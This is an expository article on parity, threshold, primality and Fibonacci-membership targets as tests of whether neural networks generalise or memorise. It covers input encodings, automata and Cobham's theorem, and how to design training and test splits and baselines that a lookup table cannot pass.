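# Parity, threshold, primality and sequence membership as tests of generalisation

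## Binary targets with a known rule, and what they are meant to show

A binary target is a function that gives every input one of two labels, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Much of applied machine learning deals with binary targets that nobody can define exactly, such as whether an email is spam. Others, such as whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones or whether an integer is prime, have a rule that fits in a line or two of code. Researchers already know the rule for these targets, so they can use them to test whether a learner has found it or only stored its examples.

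In the standard experiment, the experimenter divides a collection of correctly labelled inputs into a training set and a test set, trains the learner on the first, and uses the second only after training ends. Correct answers on inputs outside the training set count as generalisation, while correct answers only on the training examples count as memorisation.

Training accuracy cannot distinguish learning the rule from memorising the labels. Suppose that 128 of the 256 possible eight-bit strings are used for training. A function that labels all 128 correctly can give any labels to the other 128, so 2^128 different functions, about 3.4 × 10^38, have perfect training accuracy. One of them is the target, and another is a lookup table that returns the training labels and gives the more common label to every other string. If the target is "odd number of ones", the table scores 100% on the training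 set and about 50% on the rest.

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms empirical error and population error for the two quantities. The empirical error of a learned function h is the share of training examples on which h(x) differs from the true label y(x). The population error is the probability that h(x) ≠ y(x) for a new x from the same source. In the paper's experiments, on tasks that included variants of parity, pattern matching and primality, transformers often fitted a training set of 200 examples but failed on new inputs, increasingly so as the inputs grew longer.

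One network can also combine memorisation and generalisation. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) studies networks trained on arithmetic tasks with some wrong answers in the training set, which no rule can explain. It tries to separate the neurons that perform the arithmetic from those that store the wrong answers.

### What a known rule gives the experimenter

When the rule behind a binary target is known, a short program can label new examples quickly and without error. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to predict whether the first three digits of a thirty-digit binary string include an odd number of ones. About 1.07 billion such strings exist, and the training set had 1,200, which leaves enough to measure test accuracy very precisely. On 10,000 new strings, the accuracy of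 random guessing has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Positive examples can still be scarce for targets such as membership in the Fibonacci sequence, because very few integers are Fibonacci numbers.

Because the rule is always right, the experimenter also knows that the best possible score is 100% and that any shortfall comes from the learner rather than from noise in the data. In *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited*, Mutlu (2026) used a signal-processing transform and a clustering method to predict whether integers between 0 and 10,000 were odd, and scored 84.26% on unseen integers. That score might be respectable on medical records, but it is poor here because the last binary digit always gives the answer.

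A known rule also lets researchers check how a model computes its answers, as Mutlu's experiment shows. With the last digit masked, accuracy on the validation integers fell from 83.20% to 48.15%, which is chance. The pipeline had been passing that digit through more or less intact and had not computed oddness from anything else. Pearce and colleagues looked directly at the weights, the adjustable numbers inside their network. While the network was memorising, it had large weights on all thirty digits. By the time test accuracy was perfect, the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits had shrunk almost to nothing, as the rule requires.

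Some checks go further than inspection, but they are possible only when the true rule is known. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) withholds entries of a truth table from a network, then extracts from the network a polynomial formula that reproduces the withheld entries. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) trains networks small enough that their accuracy can be proved mathematically for infinitely many inputs.

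### The targets, worked on the number 55

In eight bits, 55 is 00110111 (32 + 16 + 4 + 2 + 1). The table shows it alongside 53, which differs from it in one bit, and shows how many of the 256 eight-bit inputs have the label 1.

| Target | Label is 1 when | 55 = 00110111 | 53 = 00110101 | Ones among 256 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full parity | the whole string has an odd number of ones | 1 | 0 | 128 |
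| Sparse parity on the first, fourth and last bits | those three bits include an odd number of ones | 0 | 0 | 128 |
| Parity of the integer | the last bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | 128 |
| Majority | more than half of the bits are ones | 1 | 0 | 93 |
| Repeated-bit detection | two ones stand side by side | 1 | 1 | 201 |
| Primality | the integer is prime | 0 | 1 | 54 |
| Fibonacci membership | the integer is a Fibonacci number | 1 | 0 | 13 |

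Sparse parity depends on k fixed positions out of n, and the learner has to find both the positions and the rule that combines them. With k = 3 and n = 8, there are 56 possible sets of positions. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) warns that a network can reach high training accuracy on this target without finding either the positions or the rule.

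Majority is one case of a threshold target, whose label is 1 when the number of ones reaches a set value; for a majority of eight bits the value is five. Repeated-bit detection can name other repetitions than two adjacent ones. (Exactly 55 of the 256 strings have no adjacent ones, as it happens. The counts of such strings at lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 2, 3, 5 and 8, and they go on as the Fibonacci numbers.)

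Primality and sequence membership are properties of the integer, not of the pattern of its digits. For example, 55 is not prime because it is 5 × 11, and it is a Fibonacci number because it is the sum of the two preceding Fibonacci numbers, 21 and 34. A sequence membership target can use any named sequence, such as the squares.

Dividing the last column by 256 gives the base rate, the share of inputs whose correct label is 1. The base rate affects how to interpret accuracy. For example, a learner that always answers 0 is right about Fibonacci membership on 243 of the 256 inputs, or 94.9%.

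The word "parity" has two meanings that are regularly confused. The parity of an integer is whether it is odd or even, which depends only on its last bit in binary. The parity of a bit string is whether it has an odd or even number of ones, which depends on every bit. The two agree on 55 but not on 53, which is an odd integer with an even number of ones. They disagree on exactly half of all 256 inputs, so a learner that had mastered integer parity would score 50% on string parity, the same as chance. Mutlu's paper is about integer parity, while nearly all the theory about parity being hard to learn is about string parity.

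### The learners

Most learners in this literature are neural networks. A network consists of units, and each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A common function replaces negative sums with zero. In a multilayer perceptron, the units form layers, each layer feeds the next, and the layers between input and output are called hidden. A multilayer perceptron takes a fixed number of inputs.

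A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries an internal state from step to step, so the same weights work on strings of any length. Parity suits this design. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) describes the obvious solution, an internal switch that flips whenever the relevant symbol arrives. If the switch flips at every 1, then over the string 00110111 it passes through 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, and its last position gives the parity.

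A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes all positions in parallel. Its main operation is attention, in which the network computes, for each position, a score for every position it may draw on, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the information at those positions. With equal weights, the average over the bits of 55 is 5/8, and comparing that with 1/2 shows whether most of the bits are 1s. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that small transformers learn majority and extend it to strings longer than any in training. On parity, small transformers failed to fit even the training data. Unlike memorisation, this failure shows up in training accuracy, because a learner that had found the rule would reproduce its own examples.

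Gradient descent is the usual way of adjusting the weights. A loss function L measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The method computes how L would respond to a small change in each weight w and moves every weight a short step downhill:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a random batch of examples, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent. Nothing in the formula refers to unseen inputs.

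Weight decay shrinks each weight towards zero, most often by multiplying it by a number slightly below 1 at every step. A weight stays large only if the loss gradient keeps counteracting the decay. In the thirty-digit task of Pearce and colleagues, weights on the irrelevant digits help the network memorise particular examples but are not needed to compute the rule, so decay can remove them once the network no longer relies on memorisation.

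### Early history

The early work used machines that are tiny by present standards, and its results matter now mainly for the questions they established. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 was, in its simplest form, a single unit that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ. It cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is parity on two bits. Input 00 must give 0, so θ ≥ 0. Inputs 10 and 01 must each give 1, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. Then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit outputs 1 for input 11, where XOR is 0.

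*Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) classifies targets by their order, the smallest k such that a weighted sum of predicates, each depending on at most k inputs, can decide the target. Threshold targets have order 1 and XOR has order 2. Parity on n bits has order n, so at least one predicate must cover the entire input. The proof uses symmetry. Parity depends only on the number of ones, so one can average the weights over all rearrangements of the input, and the sum becomes a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of ones. As that number runs from 0 to n, the correct answer switches n times, and a polynomial that changes sign n times has degree at least n. The paper also notes that a machine with two layers of threshold units handles parity neatly, although nobody yet had a good general method for training one.

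In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985, published as a book chapter in 1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams supplied a method for training hidden units. Backpropagation obtains their gradient by sending error signals backwards through the layers. One of their networks took 558 sweeps through the four input patterns to learn XOR. They then tried parity on two to eight bits. In the typical solution, the hidden units count the 1s in the input. One unit comes on if there is at least one 1, the next if there are at least two, and so on, with output weights that alternate between +1 and −1. The number 55 is 00110111 in binary, so five of eight such units would be on, and their weights would sum to +1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which indicates an odd number of 1s.

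Their four-bit example reached a solution of this kind (its units counted zeros instead) after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen possible patterns. Because the run trained on every pattern, it had no test set. It showed that gradient descent can find weights that compute parity, but not whether a network trained on some of the strings would give the right answers on the others. cybertronai's *N-bit parity*, a modern re-run with different input coding and starting weights, solved the four-bit task from three of five random starts, the six-bit task from one and the seven-bit task from none. In its main four-bit run, every answer was right although only two of the four hidden units counted in the textbook way, so a network can compute the rule exactly without containing the circuit its designer had in mind.

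In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) discussed the XOR network, which took 2,232 training steps (558 sweeps of four patterns). He asked which tasks the same machine would learn faster or more slowly, and whether a theory of tasks could explain the number, but refused to call the network smart or stupid. Most later work on these targets has likewise compared tasks by how learners perform on them, as well as comparing learners.

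In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), Jürgen Schmidhuber searched for short programs that print a network's weights instead of using gradient descent. This was an early use of description length as a guide to generalisation. Piepenbrock and Brugman reimplemented two of the experiments in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020). In one, a network with 100 input bits and 100 weights must output the number of ones, given three training examples. These examples barely constrain the weights, and only setting every weight to 1 gives the correct count for every string. The search found this solution with a two-instruction loop that writes 1 repeatedly. The target is a number, but comparing the output with 50 would turn the task into majority, which has a yes/no label.

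Recent interest in small algorithmic data sets dates from 2021–22 and the work of Power, Burda and colleagues, published as *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers on a random share of the equations in tables of the form a ∘ b = c, such as division modulo 97, with each number represented by a symbol without internal structure. "Binary operation" in their paper means an operation on two operands. The answer in the modular tables is one of 97 symbols, so guessing scores about 1%, not 50%. On division, with half the table used for training, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half took nearly a million steps to reach that level. They named this delay grokking. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised the training equations but did not generalise to the rest within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

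## How numbers and strings are encoded for the learner

A learner receives an integer as a list of input values chosen by the experimenter to represent it. The choice of encoding can make an easy target hard without changing any labels. In binary, 55 is 110111, and the last bit shows that it is odd. In base 3, the last digit does not determine parity, since 55 (2001) and 52 (1221) both end in 1 but only 55 is odd. Every power of 3 is odd, so an integer is odd exactly when its base-3 form contains an odd number of 1s. Finding the parity of an integer in base 3 is therefore very close to finding the parity of a string, which depends on every digit.

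### One number or one symbol per integer

The most compact encoding is a single real number, such as n/256 for the integers from 0 to 255. It suits questions about size, since one unit can compute whether n is at least 100. Parity, which needs only a single weight when the input is binary, is much harder in this form because the label changes 255 times, once between each integer and the next. If a network has one hidden layer of m units that replace negative sums with zero, its output as a function of n has at most m + 1 straight pieces. Each piece can cross the decision level only once, so the network needs at least 254 hidden units to compute parity.

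When an integer is scaled to a single number between 0 and 1, a deep network can compute its parity with far fewer parameters than a shallow one. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) analyses alternating labels on 2^k evenly spaced points. A combination of single-threshold rules needs a number of parameters exponential in k, a deep network needs a number proportional to k, and a recurrent network needs only a constant number. The deep network repeatedly folds the right half of the interval over the left, using two units to compute 2x for x up to 1/2 and 2 − 2x above it. Starting from 55/256, eight folds give 110, 220, 72, 144, 224, 64, 128 and 256, all divided by 256. The final value is 1 for an odd integer, such as 55, and 0 for an even one. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them.

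One-hot encoding gives every symbol its own input, which is 1 when the symbol is present and 0 otherwise. If each integer is a symbol, the encoding of 54 is no closer to that of 55 than to that of 200. If the training set omits 54 and 55, their inputs are 0 in every training example, so the loss gradient for the weights on those inputs is always zero. Those weights keep their random starting values, or shrink under weight decay, and the network has no basis for classifying 54 as even and 55 as odd.

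Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, made this argument precise for a different target, whether the two letters of a word are identical. Let L(D, w) be the rating that a learner trained on data D gives to word w, and let τ swap Y and Z in the second position. If D contains neither letter, then τ(D) = D. If relabelling the data and the test word together makes no difference to the learner, then L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). It follows that

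L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY)

so YZ gets the same rating as YY. For networks with random starting weights and one-hot inputs, the equality holds between the distributions of ratings. The experiments agreed. After training on the 24 words AA to XX and 48 mismatched words, networks with one, two or three hidden layers showed no sign of telling YY from YZ. When each letter was instead a pattern of three active bits out of 26, YY and ZZ scored higher on average than YZ and ZY, though far from perfectly. New letters could then share active bits with familiar ones.

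The networks of Power and colleagues generalised from symbols without internal structure. This is not a counterexample, because each number appeared in many training equations and only the pairs used for testing were new.

Binary inputs reduce the problem but do not remove it, because a bit that never varies in training is as uninformative as an unseen symbol. Kopparti and Weyde (2019), in *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, cite the psychologist Gary Marcus's finding that networks trained to detect equality on even binary numbers failed on odd ones. In Kopparti and Weyde's own experiments, plain networks had to decide whether two bit vectors were equal. Training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy stayed between 48% and 55% for vectors of 2 to 100 bits. Encoding the bits as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 raised accuracy on three-bit vectors only from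 55% to 58%. Adding units that compute |x − y| for each pair of corresponding bits raised it to 100%. This is close to changing the encoding, since the network then only has to check whether all the differences are zero.

### What the digits reveal

Let the digits of n in base b be a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, starting from the last. The remainder of n modulo d is then

n mod d = (a₀ + a₁(b mod d) + a₂(b² mod d) + …) mod d

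If d divides b, every weight after the first is 0, so the last digit alone gives the remainder. If d divides b − 1, every power of b leaves remainder 1, so all the weights are 1 and the digit sum gives the remainder. In other cases the weights usually follow a longer pattern. The table applies the formula to 55 and lists the weights from the last digit to the first.

| Modulus | Weights in base 10 | Applied to 55 | Weights in base 2 | Applied to 110111 |
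| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0, … | 5, remainder 1 | 1, 0, 0, … | 1, remainder 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, … | 5 + 5 = 10, remainder 1 | 1, 2, repeating | 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 7, remainder 1 |
| 7 | 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, repeating | 5 + 15 = 20, remainder 6 | 1, 2, 4, repeating | 1 + 2 + 4 + 0 + 2 + 4 = 13, remainder 6 |

When the base b and the divisor d have no common factor, the remainder depends on every digit. Raising the digit aᵢ by 1 adds bⁱ to the number, which changes the remainder because bⁱ is not a multiple of d. So although the digit-sum rule is short, the learner still has to combine all the digits and reduce the total modulo d.

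Experiments suggest that it matters a great deal whether a remainder can be read from the last digits or requires all of the digits. Charton (2023), in *Can transformers learn the greatest common divisor?*, trained transformers on pairs of integers up to a million, written in various bases. This task has no yes/no target, but its answers depend on such remainders. At first, the models learned only last-digit rules. In base 10 they gave 5 for pairs whose greatest common divisor was 15, and 1 for pairs whose greatest common divisor was 3 or 9, although a digit sum reveals divisibility by 3 and by 9.

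The existence of a short divisibility rule was not enough for models to compute greatest common divisors accurately. In base 30 the last digit shows divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, and in base 31 the digit sum shows the same. Models got 27 of the first 100 greatest common divisors right in base 30, but only two in base 31. Their accuracy on random pairs was 94.7% in base 30 and 61.3% in base 31, where always answering 1 would score about as well.

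Much longer training changed this in some large bases. In base 1000, accuracy on pairs with greatest common divisor 3 jumped from 0.2% to 93% within five evaluation periods, after a long plateau. Almost every integer in that experiment has at most two digits in base 1000, so the model had few digits to combine. *Int2Int* (Charton, 2025), a software manual, also shows the early preference for factors of the base in its first worked example, which uses base 1000. After 300,000 examples, the model is right on nearly all pairs with greatest common divisor 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 or 10.

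No base is best for every target. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which sends an even n to n/2 and an odd n to 3n + 1. They needed about 410 training integers to reach 90% accuracy on unseen integers in base 6, 6,200 in base 8 and 7,300 in base 2. Carries explain this result, and numeral length does not, since numerals are longer in base 6 than in base 8. When a base-6 digit is 5, tripling it and adding an incoming carry of 0, 1 or 2 gives 15, 16 or 17, all of which produce a carry of 2. In base 8, the same totals produce carries of 1, 2 and 2, so a change in the last digit can affect digits far to its left.

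Gomezjurado Gonzalez made this prediction before training and tested it again by replacing 3n + 1 with 5n + 1. The easy bases became 10 and 20, while base 6 became about as hard as base 8. Every base reached nearly full accuracy with enough data.

On a harder target function, accuracy stayed low in some bases even with more training data. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, used a function that performs many Collatz steps at once. After 300 million examples, accuracy was 99.7% in bases 24 and 32 but 25% in base 3. The number of steps depends on the final binary digits of the input. In an even base, the input's last digit determines some of these binary digits, while in an odd base they depend on all its digits. The base-11 model, with 37% accuracy, was right on nearly all inputs whose binary form ends in 001 or 1011 and on almost none of the others.

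The base also affects what researchers find inside a network. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models trained on nine-digit decimal addition developed internal patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10, and the periods followed the base. Such findings need to be compared with a baseline. Using a linear classifier, Gomezjurado Gonzalez could read n mod 16 perfectly from the internal state of a trained base-8 network, but also from an untrained network and from the raw digits.

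### Residues modulo small primes

An experimenter can also supply remainders directly. The integer 55 becomes (1, 1, 0, 6) when encoded by its remainders modulo 2, 3, 5 and 7. By the Chinese remainder theorem, these four remainders uniquely identify each integer from 0 to 209, because 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. If the target is "divisible by 7", the last remainder gives the answer. If the target is primality, a zero remainder shows that the integer is not prime, unless it equals the modulus. *Studying number theory with deep learning* (2025) uses remainders modulo the first 100 primes to study the Möbius function, which depends on an integer's prime factors.

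Size, however, is hard to read from the remainders. The neighbours 54 and 55 differ in all four remainders, while 55 and 160 differ only in the first. A threshold on n, trivial when n is given as a single real number, now requires the learner to combine the whole list. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between two arithmetic tasks: as the list of remainders grew, modular addition became easier for the models and modular multiplication harder. Addition works almost entirely one remainder at a time, whereas multiplication can produce large intermediate results that the model must reduce below the modulus.

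### Sets that a finite automaton can recognise

Automata theory explains some of these differences exactly. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, reads one digit at a time, and accepts or rejects the input depending on its final state. It can compute n mod d from the base-b digits of n by updating a running remainder r to (br + next digit) mod d at each step. For binary 110111 modulo 3, the remainders are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. A set of integers is recognisable in base b if some automaton accepts exactly its members when it reads their base-b digits.

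Powers of two are recognisable in base 2, where they are 1, 10, 100 and so on, always a single 1 followed by zeros. The Fibonacci numbers 34, 55 and 89 have no such pattern in binary (100010, 110111 and 1011001), but they do in Zeckendorf notation. Zeckendorf's theorem states that every positive integer is a sum of non-adjacent Fibonacci numbers in exactly one way. To find the sum, one subtracts the largest Fibonacci number that fits and repeats. With place values 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on from the right, 53 = 34 + 13 + 5 + 1 becomes 10101001, and 55 becomes 100000000. Every positive Fibonacci number is a 1 followed only by zeros. (Valid numerals never contain two adjacent ones.)

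Cobham's theorem (1969) states that a set of natural numbers is recognisable in both base k and base l if and only if it is eventually periodic, which means that membership repeats with a fixed period from some point on. The theorem applies when k and l are integers of at least 2 and kᵐ ≠ lⁿ for all positive integers m and n. Bases 2 and 8 do not qualify, because 2³ = 8. Chiera and Safer (2026) point out in *A Cobham theorem for expansive bases in orders of number fields* that the two bases may share prime factors, as 6 and 10 do.

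The odd numbers are periodic, so they are recognisable in every base. Powers of two are recognisable in bases 2, 4, 8 and so on, but not in base 3 or 10, because they are not eventually periodic. The same is true of the integers with an odd number of ones in binary. Squares and primes are not recognisable in any integer base, as Rigo (2012) explains in *Numeration Systems* using another theorem of Cobham's. In an infinite recognisable set, either the gaps between consecutive members stay bounded or the ratio of consecutive members exceeds some fixed number above 1 infinitely often. For squares, the gaps grow without limit and the ratio approaches 1. Primes also fail both conditions.

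*Cobham's theorem for substitutions* (Durand, 2010) covers extensions of Cobham's theorem to systems such as Fibonacci numeration. These extensions imply that no automaton recognises the Fibonacci numbers in binary or decimal, or the powers of two in Zeckendorf notation. However, success in a favourable notation is always suspect as evidence of learning. Rigo describes a system whose place values are the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, in which every positive square is written as a 1 followed by zeros. A network that identified squares in that notation would have learned to recognise that pattern of digits.

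Cobham's theorem applies to inputs of unlimited length, so it matters mainly for length generalisation. It places no limit on accuracy over eight-bit inputs, because a finite automaton can recognise any finite set. A learner may still fail to learn a set that an automaton can recognise. For example, an automaton needs only two states to compute full parity, but the small transformers trained by Altabaa and colleagues could not fit their training data on it.

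### Leading zeros, digit order and length

The number of digits in an integer shows its approximate size, and padding with leading zeros preserves this information. Among the 16 eight-bit integers that start with four zeros, seven are Fibonacci numbers, compared with six of the other 240. The number of leading zeros is therefore a useful clue to membership for a learner that knows nothing about the sequence.

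Padding numerals on the left to a fixed length also keeps each place value in the same position. Without padding, if a network counts positions from the left, the last digit of 9 is in position 1 and the last digit of 1009 is in position 4, so even a rule that uses only the last digit requires finding the end of the number. Reversing the digits also solves this problem, because the last digit then always comes first.

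Mutlu measured how much such choices can matter in the wavelet study of integer parity, where the last of the 32 input bits was the answer. With that bit in its normal place, validation accuracy was 83.20%. When it was swapped with another bit, accuracy ranged from near chance to 98.60%, depending on the position. Reversing all the bits gave 88.75%, and padding with zeros on the right instead of the left gave 65.20%. On integers up to 100,000, increasing the training set from 500 to 80,000 examples raised accuracy only from 79.47% to 79.72%.

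Leading zeros caused errors outside the training range. The main model's training integers needed at most 14 bits, so the other 18 input bits were always zero. Accuracy fell to 59.69% on integers from 100,001 to 1,000,000, and nearly all the errors were even numbers labelled odd. Models retrained on integers of a single bit length, up to 20 bits, scored between 78% and 88%, so the size of the integers alone does not explain the drop. An automaton can stay in its starting state until the first non-zero digit, but this pipeline had no equivalent way to ignore leading zeros.

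## Building training and test sets that a stored table cannot pass

After choosing an encoding, the experimenter decides which inputs to use for training and which to keep for testing. If a lookup table can score well on the test set, a good score from a network is no evidence that it found the rule. Before any training, the experimenter can count the inputs in the domain, remove duplicates across the split, set the base rate, choose the negatives, hold out longer inputs, and compute what some trivial methods would score, in that order.

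### Counting the domain and removing duplicates

Suppose the experimenter draws 200 training strings at random, with replacement, from the 256 eight-bit strings. Each draw misses a given string with probability 255/256, so all 200 draws miss it with probability (255/256)^200, or about 0.457. The training set therefore contains about 139 different strings, or 54% of the domain, and the other 61 draws are repeats.

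Now suppose that the test strings come from the same 256. Let c be the share of test inputs that the learner saw in training, and p the base rate. The table is right on every input it has stored, which contributes c. On the remaining 1 − c it gives the more common label, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). Its expected accuracy is

c + (1 − c) · max(p, 1 − p)

For full parity, p is 1/2, so the table scores 0.543 + 0.457 × 0.5, or about 77%. Anyone who took 50% as chance would mistake this for partial success on a hard target. With 1,000 draws, the table would cover 98% of the domain and score 99%. Longer strings soon solve the problem, as these figures for 200 random draws show.

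| Bits | Possible strings | Share covered by training | Lookup table's score on parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 256 | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17.8% | 58.9% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.3% | 50.2% |

Training on the full truth table, as Rumelhart and colleagues did for four-bit parity, makes c equal to 1, so the formula gives 100% for every target. Such a run does not measure generalisation. In *Adaptive Learning with Binary Neurons*, Torres-Moreno and Gordon (2018) tested parity for 2 to 11 bits with an algorithm that adds hidden units one at a time. It always found the smallest network for that design, with one hidden unit per bit. They still called parity unrepresentative, because "learning is exhaustive and generalization cannot be tested".

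Partial overlap between training and test sets is easier to miss. The third Monk's problem, a benchmark with 432 possible inputs, is normally scored on all of them, including the 122 in the training set. Six of the training labels are wrong, so a stored table gets 116 of those 122 right. If it also gets about half of the other 310 right, it scores roughly 63%. The best general-purpose neural networks made 12 errors, which is an error rate of 2.8% on all 432 inputs, but the rate on the 310 unseen inputs could be as high as 3.9% if all 12 errors were among them.

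It also helps to count each class separately, because one class can be small enough to produce duplicates even when the domain is large. Torres-Moreno and Gordon trained networks to decide whether a ring of bits has fewer than two clumps, and generated the training and test sets independently. If a clump is an unbroken run of ones, only 92 of the 1,024 ten-bit rings have fewer than two, made up of two uniform rings and 90 with a single run. For 25 bits the number is 602, out of 33.5 million. The sampling favoured rings with few clumps, so the same rings probably appeared in both sets even at 25 bits.

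Splitting the distinct inputs into training and test parts before sampling from each prevents the same input from appearing in both. Inputs that differ only in form, such as 55 with and without leading zeros, count as the same input. With no overlap, a stored table can do no better on the test set than a constant answer.

On a small balanced domain, the table can score below 50%. If 128 of the 256 strings go into training and 68 of them have odd parity, the table outputs "odd" for every test string, but only 60 of the 128 test strings are odd. In leave-one-out testing, which trains on 255 strings and tests on the remaining one, the table scores 0% because removing any string makes its label the rarer one in the training set.

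A small domain also leaves few strings to test on. If 117 unseen strings remain, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, so a guesser could reach 59%.

### Setting the base rate

Parity has a base rate of 50% at every length, but for many targets positive strings are much rarer. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) introduces FLaRe, a benchmark built from 18 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, so membership in it is a binary target. One of the 18, Repeat 01, consists of the empty string, 01, 0101 and so on. It contains only one of the roughly 1.1 trillion binary strings of length 40, so a learner that always answers 0 is almost perfect on random strings of that length.

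One solution is to report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive inputs and the accuracy on negative inputs. Any constant answer then scores 50%. If the training set covers the same share c of both classes, the table scores c + (1 − c)/2 whatever the base rate, because it gives every unseen input the same answer, which is right for one class and wrong for the other. After 200 draws from the eight-bit integers, a table for Fibonacci membership has an expected accuracy of about 98% but a balanced accuracy of 77%, the same as for parity.

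The other solution, which Butoi and colleagues chose, is to make half of the examples positive. Repeat 01 has only 21 members of length 40 or less, so each appears more than 200 times in a training set of 10,000 examples. This leaves no positive strings of those lengths for testing, so the study has no short held-out test for this target. Balancing also means that changing one bit of an input often changes its label, which almost never happens with uniformly random strings because nearly all of them are negative.

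### Choosing the negatives

With equal classes, the score depends heavily on which negatives the test includes. A learner that has not learned the rule for Repeat 01 might accept any string that begins with 01010101. Only one random string in 256 begins that way, so the learner scores 99.8% on a mixture of positives and random strings of length 40. If each negative is instead a positive string with one randomly chosen bit flipped, the flipped bit lies outside the first eight in 80% of cases. The learner wrongly accepts those strings, and its score falls to 60%.

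Hard negatives are inputs labelled 0 that closely resemble inputs labelled 1. In FLaRe, Butoi and colleagues generate them without language-specific rules. Half of the proposed negatives have a random length and random symbols. For the other half, the program makes a random number of edits to a positive string, each inserting, replacing or deleting one symbol. Two edits are half as likely as one, three are half as likely as two, and so on. The program uses a membership test to discard any proposal that is actually positive, then tries again. This becomes impractical if nearly every string is positive.

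*MLRegTest* (2023), a benchmark for regular languages (those that a finite automaton can recognise), uses a stricter design. Two of its four test sets contain strings no longer than the longest training strings, and the other two contain longer ones. At each length, one set contains random strings and the other contains pairs from the "border" of the language, each made up of one positive and one negative string a single edit apart. A learner that cannot tell the strings in a pair apart gets exactly one of them right, so it scores 50% on the border tests. Comparing this with its score on the random tests shows how much of its success there depended on easy negatives.

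Edited negatives make little difference for parity. Flipping any bit changes the label, so every negative is already one edit from a positive. The editing method mostly fails for majority. In FLaRe's positive majority strings, the number of ones is equally likely to be anything from just over half the length to the full length. A few edits make such a string negative only if its count was already close to half. The program therefore discards most edited strings, and at lengths in the hundreds nearly all negatives are random strings.

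How positives are sampled can also leave clues. For regular languages, Butoi and colleagues generate positives by a random walk through an automaton, giving equal probability to every available action in a state and then conditioning on the length. In the usual two-state automaton for parity, the even state has two actions, reading 0 or reading 1, and the odd state has a third, stopping. At length 3, the positive strings 001, 010, 100 and 111 have probabilities of 36%, 24%, 16% and 24%. In long positive strings, 48% of the bits are ones, compared with 50% in random negatives. A rule that labels a string positive when fewer than 49% of its bits are ones would score about 55% on strings of up to 500 bits, without computing parity. *MLRegTest* avoids this clue by giving all positive strings of the same length equal probability.

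### Holding out longer inputs

Testing on strings longer than any in training is the simplest way to make c zero, because a table of training strings has no entries for them. It is also a harder test, since many rules that agree on short strings disagree on long ones.

The longer strings also have to stay out of model selection. Experimenters usually keep a validation set, separate from the training and test sets, to decide when to stop training and which network to report. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) trained small LSTMs on strings of n a's followed by n b's. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps. The training strings went up to n = 21, and the validation strings covered n = 22 to 71. The researchers tried 3,360 training configurations and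 selected the network with the lowest validation loss.

That network was right on every string up to n = 72 and failed at n = 73, just beyond the validation range. It would have scored perfectly on a test that stopped at n = 70. On strings up to n = 1,500, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right. Lan and colleagues also built an LSTM of the same size by hand that is correct for every n, so the architecture was not the obstacle. The trained network's count drifted slightly, and from n = 73 it accepted strings with one b too few.

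### Baselines and controls

Before training, the experimenter can score simple rules on the actual test set, starting with a constant answer, then a lookup table, then classifiers that see only one feature, such as the first bit, the length or the number of ones.

Such classifiers can do surprisingly well. Majority and full parity agree on 163 of the 256 eight-bit strings. The agreement consists of the 99 strings with zero, two or four ones, which both targets label 0, and the 64 with five or seven, which both label 1. A single threshold unit that computes majority therefore scores 63.7% on parity, so on this domain a score in the low sixties is no evidence of anything beyond counting. For n bits the best rule that only compares the number of ones with a cut-off has an accuracy of

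1/2 + C(n − 1, ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋) / 2ⁿ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. At 16 bits this is 59.8%, and at 30 bits it is still 57.2%.

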